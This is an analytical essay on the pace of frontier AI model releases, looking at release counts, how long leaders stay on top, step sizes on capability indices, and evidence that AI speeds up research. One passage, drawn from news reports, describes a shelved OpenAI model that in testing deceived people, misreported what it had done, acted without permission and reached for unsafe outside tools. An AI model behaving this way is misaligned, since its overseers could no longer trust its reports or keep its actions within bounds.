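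SwiftAlerts counted 17 flagship releases from the five companies in the year to June 2026, or about one every three weeks. Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled over the period, and OpenAI's more than doubled. The analysis has at least one error. SwiftAlerts says that Meta released no flagships that year and had released no frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score just above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from four months earlier. The counting rule is also hard to apply consistently. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, minor updates that change only the number after the decimal point, yet it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

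Another way to define a frontier release is by a minimum score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July 2026 that the number of companies with a model scoring at least 51 points on its index had risen from two to six in six weeks, and that four companies had launched models within eight days. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest among the new models and entered the index in third place. As with a fixed amount of training compute, more companies will pass a fixed score over time even if the best models stop improving, so a burst of launches like this mainly shows that more companies have come close to the leaders.

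### How long the best model stays the best

Record-setting releases are much rarer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

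The wait between releases varies by a factor of more than ten across these definitions.

| What counts | Period | Number | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release from ten companies (Keenable) | 2025 | 84 | 4 days |
| Flagship releases from five companies (SwiftAlerts) | Year to June 2026 | 17 | 3 weeks |
| New leader on the ECI (The Decoder) | February 2024 to June 2026 | 17 | 7 weeks |

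Keenable's report also counts record-setting releases, using a different index. It gives the average wait for a new record, taken over the last five, as 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 days at the end of 2025 and 28 days in July 2026. These averages are hard to compare because they cover very different lengths of time. The 147-day average covers two years, including most of GPT-4's long lead, while the 16-day average covers only 11 weeks, so a few launches close together in the autumn of 2025 could have produced the low figure.

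The ECI does not show the same swing. These are its leaders from GPT-5 onward, worked out from the dates and scores Epoch AI published in summer 2026.

| Model | Company | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
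| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | at least 54 |

The three leads that ended in 2025 lasted 42 days on average, and the next three lasted 44, so new leaders were not arriving any faster, at least over this period. Of the 29 models in the data that came out between late January and mid-June 2026, only six beat every earlier model, and those six came out on three dates.

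The table also shows that short leads don't always mean rivals are overtaking one another. In four of the six changes of leader, OpenAI replaced its own model, and it held the lead for all but 23 of 313 days. The Decoder takes the short leads as evidence that competition has become much fiercer. But Globaia's *The Race No One Agreed To Run* counts only 12 changes from one laboratory to another since March 2023, so at least five of The Decoder's 17 changes probably took place within a single company.

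Some of the leads are too narrow to be certain. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 0.3 points higher. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 fell 0.3 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro's record, and Epoch's margin of error for each model was several points in either direction. If Fable 5 had scored slightly better, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would have ended after 47 days. The number of leaders and the length of their leads can therefore change whenever Epoch recalculates its scores.

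The length of a lead also depends on whether models are dated by announcement or release. Epoch AI's records show OpenAI's o1 leading for 104 days, the second-longest lead on the index. It lasted that long because Epoch dates the next two leaders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, by their release in spring 2025. But OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after the date Epoch uses for o1. If Epoch had used announcement dates, o1's lead would have lasted less than a week, although the o3 announced in December may not have been identical to the one released in April.

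GPT-4's year at the top is also a poor guide to the normal pace in the past. The Decoder calls the model an outlier at launch, and other companies needed a year to match it. The index compares language models, so it cannot show how long the best program typically led in 2016. AlphaGo is one example from that time. Its successive versions appeared five, ten and nine months apart, and each was the strongest Go program until the next one arrived. These gaps are much longer than seven weeks but shorter than GPT-4's lead.

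### What people remember from 2016

Comparing AlphaGo with the launches of a single month in 2026 makes the increase in releases look far larger than it is by any of these counts. Most releases are forgotten within a few years, so the past would seem to have had fewer of them even if the number had never changed.

A tracker like the one Keenable used would have listed all four main versions of AlphaGo, but most people remember one. Google's neural version of Translate, from late 2016, would qualify as notable on its number of users alone, but it rarely appears in accounts of that year.

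A fair comparison applies the same filter to both periods, such as Epoch's notable models or, much more strictly, the few models that people later consider important. For 2016, most people would name only AlphaGo. For 2025, a timeline of significant releases in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes four models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

| Filter | 2016 | 2025 |
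|---|---|---|
| Notable models in Epoch's database | 49 | 95 |
| Models picked out later as important | 1 | 4 |

Comparing the models someone remembers from 2016 with a full list for 2025 makes the increase look like 1 to 95. With the same filter for both years, the increase is from 49 to 95 for full lists, or from 1 to 4 for remembered models. The second comparison is very rough, because people have had ten years to forget models from 2016 and only a few months to forget those from 2025. By 2035, people may remember one or two of the four.

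A model can also be memorable without breaking a record. Of the four models in Stanford HAI's timeline, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ever led the ECI. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 introduced a cheaper way of training models to reason, and US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value after its release.

Keenable's tracker has the same bias towards the present. Only eight of its 223 releases date from before 2023, although the list begins in June 2018. Stanford HAI's newer figures include 324 notable models from 2018 to 2022. It was reasonable to leave most of these out of the tracker because they were not language models from large companies, but a chart of its entries makes those years look almost empty.

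Even Epoch AI's count of 49 notable models for 2016 is probably too low. To find current models, Epoch runs an automated search every week and watches the news. For older ones, its staff have relied more on literature reviews, histories of the field and highly cited papers, which tend to include work that later proved important. A 2016 model that briefly held a record and was then forgotten was therefore less likely to enter the database than a similar model would be today.

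## Why do laboratories release models more often?

Faster research would lead to more frequent releases, but so would several changes in how AI companies do business. They now sell their models, compete with rivals of nearly equal strength, update existing models between generations, and offer each generation in several versions. These changes can shorten the time between releases even if research doesn't speed up. Larger budgets and help from AI can also speed up the research itself. AI clearly does a great deal of work inside the laboratories, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the increase in releases is due to it.

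### From demonstrations to products

DeepMind did not sell AlphaGo, so it had no reason to release versions between the ones it needed for a match or a paper. AlphaGo Zero, for example, grew steadily stronger over days of training. A company with paying customers could have released a stronger version each day from the same research.

Language model companies earn money from subscriptions and from other firms' use of their models, so an improvement earns nothing until it is released. Even a modest one can be worth releasing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra include slides, documents and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely and "read less like AI". Office workers may pay for such improvements, even though they would not have justified a public match like AlphaGo's in 2016.

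Commercial pressure explains much of why laboratories release models more often now than in AlphaGo's time. It explains less of the increase since 2023, because OpenAI was already selling access to its models by then.

### Rivals at nearly the same level

The leading companies' models now score very close to one another. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings. In March 2026, the top ratings were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI (Stanford HAI, 2026). By the Elo formula, Anthropic's model should win only about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI's. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on Artificial Analysis's index, and Meta's best model was five points behind.

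When rivals are this close, a small update can put a company in first place, and a company that waits may launch a model that is already behind. OpenAI faced little of this pressure during the year GPT-4 led. Stanford HAI adds that the narrow gaps push companies to compete on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields, which gives them reasons to release models that don't set overall records.

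Competition can also persuade companies to release finished models sooner, but this makes releases more frequent only for a while. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and tests each one for six months before release. If it cuts testing to two months, two models come out at about the same time, and then releases return to one every four months. To release more often permanently, the company must finish more models or divide its progress into smaller steps.

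### New versions of an existing base model

Companies can release smaller updates because they build a language model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, is a long and expensive run that produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use software and reason at length. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. A company can repeat the later stages on the same base model and release the result as a new version.

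DeepSeek showed how soon a laboratory can follow one model with another by training the same base model further. It released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which it trained from V3's base model, 25 days later. By the company's figures, the extra training took about 5% as much computing time as V3 had. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming, so a model released soon after another can still be a large improvement.

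OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the product of years of research and large investments in pre-training and later stages. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. That is very little time for a full new training run, so OpenAI probably trained the existing base model further.

Splitting a year's improvements into more releases doesn't increase the year's progress. Epoch AI accounts for release frequency in one of its checks on whether progress has sped up, because more frequent releases can "mechanically" make progress look faster.

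### Several models from one generation

Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same month. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 line had four models. Willison found the prices confusing because Argon and Carbon cost the same, and Google left Argon out when it presented the line-up with Neon.

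Some models released separately differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable refuses certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which makes it suitable for general use. A tracker can count these as two releases even though Anthropic trained one model. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists variants such as GPT-6.1 Terra Pro separately and attributes 32 releases in 180 days to OpenAI.

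Over about two months in 2026, Anthropic released three models that did not raise its own best level of capability, according to its system cards, the reports on its tests before release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, although it was the best Sonnet so far. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These models may still have been useful to customers who wanted a cheaper model or could not get the strongest one.

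### Money, staff and computing power

A company that needs a year to develop a model can release one every six months if it pays for two teams and starts them six months apart. With four teams it can release one every three months, though each team still takes a year.

A larger budget, unlike a longer product list, can also produce real progress, because it lets a company try more ideas at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes most AI research as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, the pace depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results. AlphaGo's team, large for a Go project in 2015, would be a small part of a leading laboratory now.

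Better software can get more computation from the same budget. SwiftAlerts cites FlashAttention-4, a program for a central calculation in Transformers, which reached 71% utilisation of Nvidia's B200 chip in March 2026. That figure covers only this calculation, which is one of many parts of a training run.

No public data show how many of the extra releases resulted from extra spending. If spending is the main cause, releases will keep getting more frequent only as long as budgets or efficiency keep rising.

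### Mollick's test for AI that improves itself

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, proposed a way for outsiders to detect AI's help with companies' research. He argued on 19 June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies would be expected to release models, products and harnesses (the software around a model that lets it use tools) more and more often. He saw this at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other laboratory, including those that had seemed to be catching up a year earlier (Mollick, 2026).

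The idea is that staff use the current model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which then arrives sooner and helps more with the one after that. The released model does not rewrite itself, and people remain part of the process. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback of this kind, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Weak feedback is enough for Mollick's argument.

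SwiftAlerts tested the claim the next day using its count of flagship models. The last column of this table is calculated from SwiftAlerts' figures.

| Company | Releases, start of 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last 12 months | Share in the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 40% |

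SwiftAlerts concluded that the data fit Mollick's description. The yearly rate of releases rose at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google's stayed nearly flat through 2025 and then jumped in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek released models at a steady pace, and Meta appeared to have stopped, although the chart leaves out its Muse Spark model of April 2026.

The difference between the companies is less clear than this suggests. If a company released models at a constant rate, about 29% of its releases would fall in the last 12 months. Google's share exceeded that by as much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did, though its increase was more sudden. The numbers are also very small. If Anthropic's 13 releases had been spread at random over the whole period, there would be about a one in seven chance of six or more falling in the last year. One of the 13 is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said was not an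 advance on its best model.

A timeline that Mollick shared on 30 May partly avoids the problem of minor updates. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026), it included only models that beat their predecessors by at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI and Anthropic still seemed to be speeding up. The timeline doesn't show what caused these releases, however. As SwiftAlerts acknowledges, more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same chart.

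If self-improvement explains the faster releases, the waits between them should keep shrinking. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) made this prediction in February, when OpenAI had just updated Codex, its programming product, after less than two months. The post suggested that after the third update within a year, updates might start to come monthly.

So far, OpenAI's releases have not followed that pattern. The waits for GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were between four and seven weeks. The waits for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 averaged about 66 days, and the wait for GPT-6.2 Astra was 75 days. These longer waits are weak evidence against self-improvement, because OpenAI had planned to release another Astra model in October, which would have made the last wait roughly four to eight weeks.

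### What the companies report about AI's help

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

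The company also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The programmers used much weaker tools than Anthropic's staff have now, so the result casts doubt on self-assessment more than it shows that AI still slows people down.

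Tests with a fixed goal give stronger evidence. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude is weaker at choosing what to work on, which Anthropic still considers a human advantage.

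A large gain in coding can produce a much smaller gain overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that writing code is half the work of developing a model and becomes eight times faster. The whole project then speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8 times. Even if writing code took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. The half is an invented figure, but the example shows how Claude could write most of the code without doubling Anthropic's pace.

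Anthropic's safety assessments are more cautious than its productivity figures. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Earlier that year, Mythos Preview had improved on previous models by more than the trend implied, but Anthropic attributed the extra improvement to causes other than AI-accelerated research. METR objects that AI could speed up research substantially before it can replace researchers, so its inability to replace them does not rule out acceleration.

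A newer measure is how much of the research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its AI research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had reached AL5. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

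The rise from 1% to 26% shows a large change in how Anthropic works, but not how much sooner a model is ready, since supervised agents may do extra work that people would have skipped, or wait for the same computers as everyone else. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, names data and compute as bottlenecks. In the same article, Mollick finds "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, along with sincere belief.

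Outsiders have little evidence of how much AI speeds up model development. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but this does not show how much time they saved. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measurements instead, such as how companies divide research spending between capital and people.

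Based on these figures, AI probably helps Anthropic prepare releases faster, particularly through engineering. The figures do not show that this help matters more than competition, money or smaller steps between releases.

### Finished models that wait or never come out

Companies seldom publish when they finish a model, so it is hard to tell whether the delay before release has shortened. The known delays vary widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, but the general public could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, at least ten weeks later. A week after that launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 as "not currently available for use".

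OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-6 Astra took "some extra time" because of the safety and alignment standards it had to meet, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help but did not meet those standards. OpenAI scrapped the model's October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* of 28 September 2026. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

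GPT-6.1 fell short in several areas, including staying within its authorised scope. This was a step backwards, because OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra as better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls GPT-6.1 a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news. A count of releases therefore includes two Astra models for the autumn, although OpenAI had built at least three. A pause in training can have a longer effect, because it delays the work itself. OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that the company had only recently started again, after cutting off the models' internet access.

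## Does each new model add less than its predecessors did?

Since the end of 2024, the typical record-setting model has raised the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by less than the typical record-setter of 2024 did. This is mostly because two OpenAI launches in autumn 2024 raised the best score more than any others since GPT-4. Recent models add more than the record-setters before those two did. The size of the gain from one model to the next also helps explain why GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, disappointed many people although it was far better than GPT-4.

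### Smaller steps, more often

The rate of improvement is the number of record-setting releases per year times the average gain from each one. If records become more frequent while the rate stays the same, the average gain must shrink, so small gains alone are not evidence of a slowdown.

In Epoch AI's scores from summer 2026, records came more often after December 2024, but each added less on average. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9 in February 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December. In those 292 days, six new models set records and raised the best score by 15.9 points. That is 7.5 records a year at 2.6 points each, or about 20 points a year. Over the next 492 days, up to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 in April 2026, another fifteen models raised the best score by 18.6 points. That is about 11 records a year at 1.2 points each, or about 14 points a year.

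Some of these models came out on the same day. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 together with the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, and both beat every earlier model. The table also shows the result of counting only the best model from each day.

| Period | What counts | Records per year | Average step (points) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to o1 | Every record-setting model | 7.5 | 2.6 | 20 |
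| Claude 3 Opus to o1 | Best model of each day | 6.3 | 3.2 | 20 |
| o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | Every record-setting model | 11.1 | 1.2 | 14 |
| o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | Best model of each day | 7.4 | 1.9 | 14 |

Merging same-day releases can't change the rate of progress, because the total gain and the time stay the same, but it does change how much of that rate comes from the frequency of records and how much from their size. When every model counts separately, records became nearly 50% more frequent and the average step shrank by roughly half. When same-day releases are merged, records became only about 20% more frequent and the average step shrank by about 40%.

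More frequent records did not make up for the smaller steps in this comparison. With steps of 1.9 points, companies would have needed nearly 11 record-setting days a year to match the 2024 rate, but they had about seven.

### Two unusually large steps

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, arrived in the first period. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and o1-mini raised the best score by 6.6 points. The full o1 added 6.2 points in December. Together, o1-mini and the full o1 produced 80% of the gain in the first period.

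The steps before them were small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by one point, and the next three record-setters added 0.7, 1.2 and 1.2 points. The average step after o1 is 1.9 points, nearly twice the average of these four. The Decoder rightly describes the jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, but those models were exceptional even in their own time.

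Steps did not get steadily smaller after o1 either. The first five record-setting days added an average of 1.5 points each, and the next five added 2.2. The last step, GPT-5.5 Pro, was the largest of the ten at 3.4 points.

The choice of starting point can reverse the result. Claude 3 Opus came at the end of a year in which the best score hardly moved, so starting there leaves out the slow year and keeps the fast autumn. Starting instead with GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 3.4 record-setting days a year up to o1, at 2.8 points each, or about 10 points a year. The 14 points a year after o1 are then a speed-up of more than 40%, rather than the slowdown of about 30% shown in the table. Epoch AI fits straight lines through all the record-setters of each period to avoid depending on two end points.

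### Steps smaller than the margin of error

Many of the individual steps are too small to be certain. In the September 2026 edition of the index, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but GPT-5's score of 150 lies well inside GPT-5 Pro's 90% confidence interval of 148.9 to 152.5. GPT-5 Pro may therefore have been no better on the tests. Overlapping ranges don't prove that there was no improvement, however, because Epoch estimates all the scores together and some errors probably affect neighbouring models in the same way.

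The September edition also changed the list of records. Claude Opus 4.6 had been one of the fifteen models that set a record after o1, but on the revised scores it fell 0.1 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Fable 5, which had narrowly missed the record in the summer edition, now held it by 0.8 points.

These changes hardly affect the rate. With the September scores, it is still about 20 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to o1 and 14 from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Including Fable 5 lowers the second figure to 13.4. Epoch notes that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads moderately. It would also leave fewer, larger steps with the same total gain. The average step of 1.9 points therefore depends as much on how finely someone divides the progress as on the models.

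### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI's numbered generations allow a comparison of larger steps. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Few benchmarks suit all three models, because most tests on which GPT-3 could score at all were saturated before GPT-5 came out. Epoch therefore chose different tests for each pair, preferring those that AI researchers cited widely at the time and that were hard for the older model. It found dramatic gains for both pairs.

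This method shows what people at the time could have noticed, but not which gain was larger. Tests that the older model failed leave the newer one plenty of room to improve, so large gains were likely from the start. Epoch calls its method naive and the comparison subjective. It also measured gains in percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Epoch had no results for the original GPT-4 on some tests, so it used later versions, which probably understates the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

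METR's time horizon puts all three models on one scale. The horizons in this table are METR's estimates as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reported them in August 2025, rounded, so they don't exactly match Epoch's multiples. The doubling times are calculated from the multiples and the release dates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Gain over previous generation | Doubling time |
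|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 36-fold in 34 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25-fold in 29 months | 6.2 months |

The time horizon grew by a smaller multiple from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete interprets this as a relative slowdown, while noting that GPT-5 had five months less. Adjusting for those five months reverses the comparison. At the earlier pace, the time horizon would have grown about 21-fold in 29 months, and it grew 25-fold. That difference is too small to show a real speed-up, particularly since it rests on three estimates for mostly software tasks. But the time horizons don't suggest that progress was slower between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

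### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Many journalists concluded in August 2025 that AI was slowing down. *Obsolete* quotes such headlines from *New Scientist*, the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times*. The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that improvements were slowing down and were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases".

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, and Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 150.1 on the day of its release. Epoch fitted this line in 2026 using data that included GPT-5 and later models, so it did not forecast GPT-5's score, but it does show that GPT-5 fit the trend of the models released before and after it. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* observed at the time that GPT-5 was also on trend in METR's chart.

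GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4, but most of the gain had already arrived in earlier models. In the September edition, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher. OpenAI's o3-pro had reached 147.5 two months before GPT-5, so about 90% of the improvement was already available, and GPT-5 added the last 2.5 points. Interconnects noted that progress on tests had felt slow for a while "because model releases are so frequent and each individual step is smaller".

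How big the step felt depended on which model someone had been using.

| Change of model | Older model's ECI score | Newer model's ECI score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, 2023 | 113 | 126 | 13 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, 2025 | 129 | 150 | 21 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5, 2025 | 147.5 | 150 | 2.5 |

GPT-4o powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 until GPT-5 replaced it. By these scores, someone who had used only GPT-4o got a larger improvement from GPT-5 in 2025 than ChatGPT users got from GPT-4 in 2023. The score for GPT-3.5 is uncertain by several points, and GPT-5's score is for its high reasoning setting, which ChatGPT did not use for many everyday questions. Interconnects nevertheless expected 99% of ChatGPT's users to be very happy with the upgrade. The journalists and AI researchers who wrote the reviews were more likely to have used o3 or a rival's latest model.

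The name raised expectations too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 61* points out that people had used "GPT-5" as shorthand for the next generation of AI ever since GPT-4. Wildeford's *GPT-5* repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name and found each too weak. Obsolete argues that o3 would have seemed worthier of it, because in December 2024 it beat the previous best results on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points. Giving o3 the name would have changed the size of the step people associated with "GPT-5", but not the rate of improvement.

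OpenAI also handled the launch badly. It made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning and relied on a router to send each question to a suitable version of the model. The router failed immediately, and OpenAI gave paying users their old models back, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Some charts in the presentation were mislabeled. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-5 "a good, but not great, model" that OpenAI had presented as a very big deal.

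### Was there a slowdown in 2025?

*New Scientist*'s article said that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked for examples, the article's writer named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-4's scores on both tests were already too high for another gain of the same size to be possible. GPT-5's improvement on HumanEval also looks better when measured by failures, which fell from 33% of problems to under 7%.

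Bader and a second expert in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Licato, make the different argument that each improvement is becoming harder to achieve. This can be true even if the rate of improvement stays the same, if companies keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and projects about $9 billion for 2025. If the best score rises by a similar amount each year while spending nearly doubles, each point costs much more than the last, and the frequency of new records would not show that increase.

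GPT-5 is a poor test of whether larger training runs still produce better models, because its run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-4's final training run used nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3's, and GPT-4.5's about 18 times as much as GPT-4's. GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, though Epoch labels this estimate speculative. OpenAI probably chose a smaller run because a larger one would have taken longer and rivals were close.

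GPT-4.5 is better evidence for the sceptics. It was the largest GPT model yet when OpenAI released it in February 2025, but it scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. By then, increasing size alone was evidently not the fastest way to improve models. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports that some people spoke of the end of progress through pre-training. It accepts that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4 but denies that progress had stalled. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, which supports the second claim better than the first.

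People who sensed a slowdown in August 2025 were partly right about the preceding months. The best ECI score rose at about 20 points a year in 2024, but at only about 11 a year between o1 and GPT-5. The rise then sped up to about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The last two periods are each shorter than nine months, so one strong or weak model can change their figures considerably.

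### What is an ECI point worth?

A smaller step on the index can still be a larger improvement in practice. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. If five points still correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, as they did at the index's launch, the average step since o1 lengthens the horizon by about 30%. That increase is three minutes if the previous record-holder could handle ten-minute tasks, and three hours if it could handle ten-hour tasks.

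How much a new model improves on the old one at a given job depends on how well the old one did it. Suppose a job behaves like a benchmark with difficulty 140 and steepness 0.2. A five-point gain raises the success rate of a model at 140 from 50% to 73%, which most users would notice. The same gain raises the success rate of a model at 160 from 98.2% to 99.3%. Someone who checks every answer would hardly see a difference, but a company that runs the job thousands of times a day without checking would have less than half as many failures.

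Users' preferences can therefore move very differently from the index. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena leaderboard with a rating of 1,526, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1,503. At those ratings, people would prefer the newer model's answer only about 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 2.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI, but Arena's voters rated it 21 points lower. Many of the questions people ask on Arena are probably too easy to separate the best models.

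Voters saw a much clearer difference in web page design, which Arena ranks separately. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 96 points higher than Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, and so should win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

The ECI also leaves out price. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with an ECI score just below Fable 5's. Epoch rated the two equal in software engineering alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Opus 5 set a record on Artificial Analysis's index, with 61 points to Fable 5's 60, and cost $2.03 per task against $2.75. Its step size on the ECI was zero, but customers could get nearly the same capability for about a quarter less.

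## Has the rate of improvement itself gone up?

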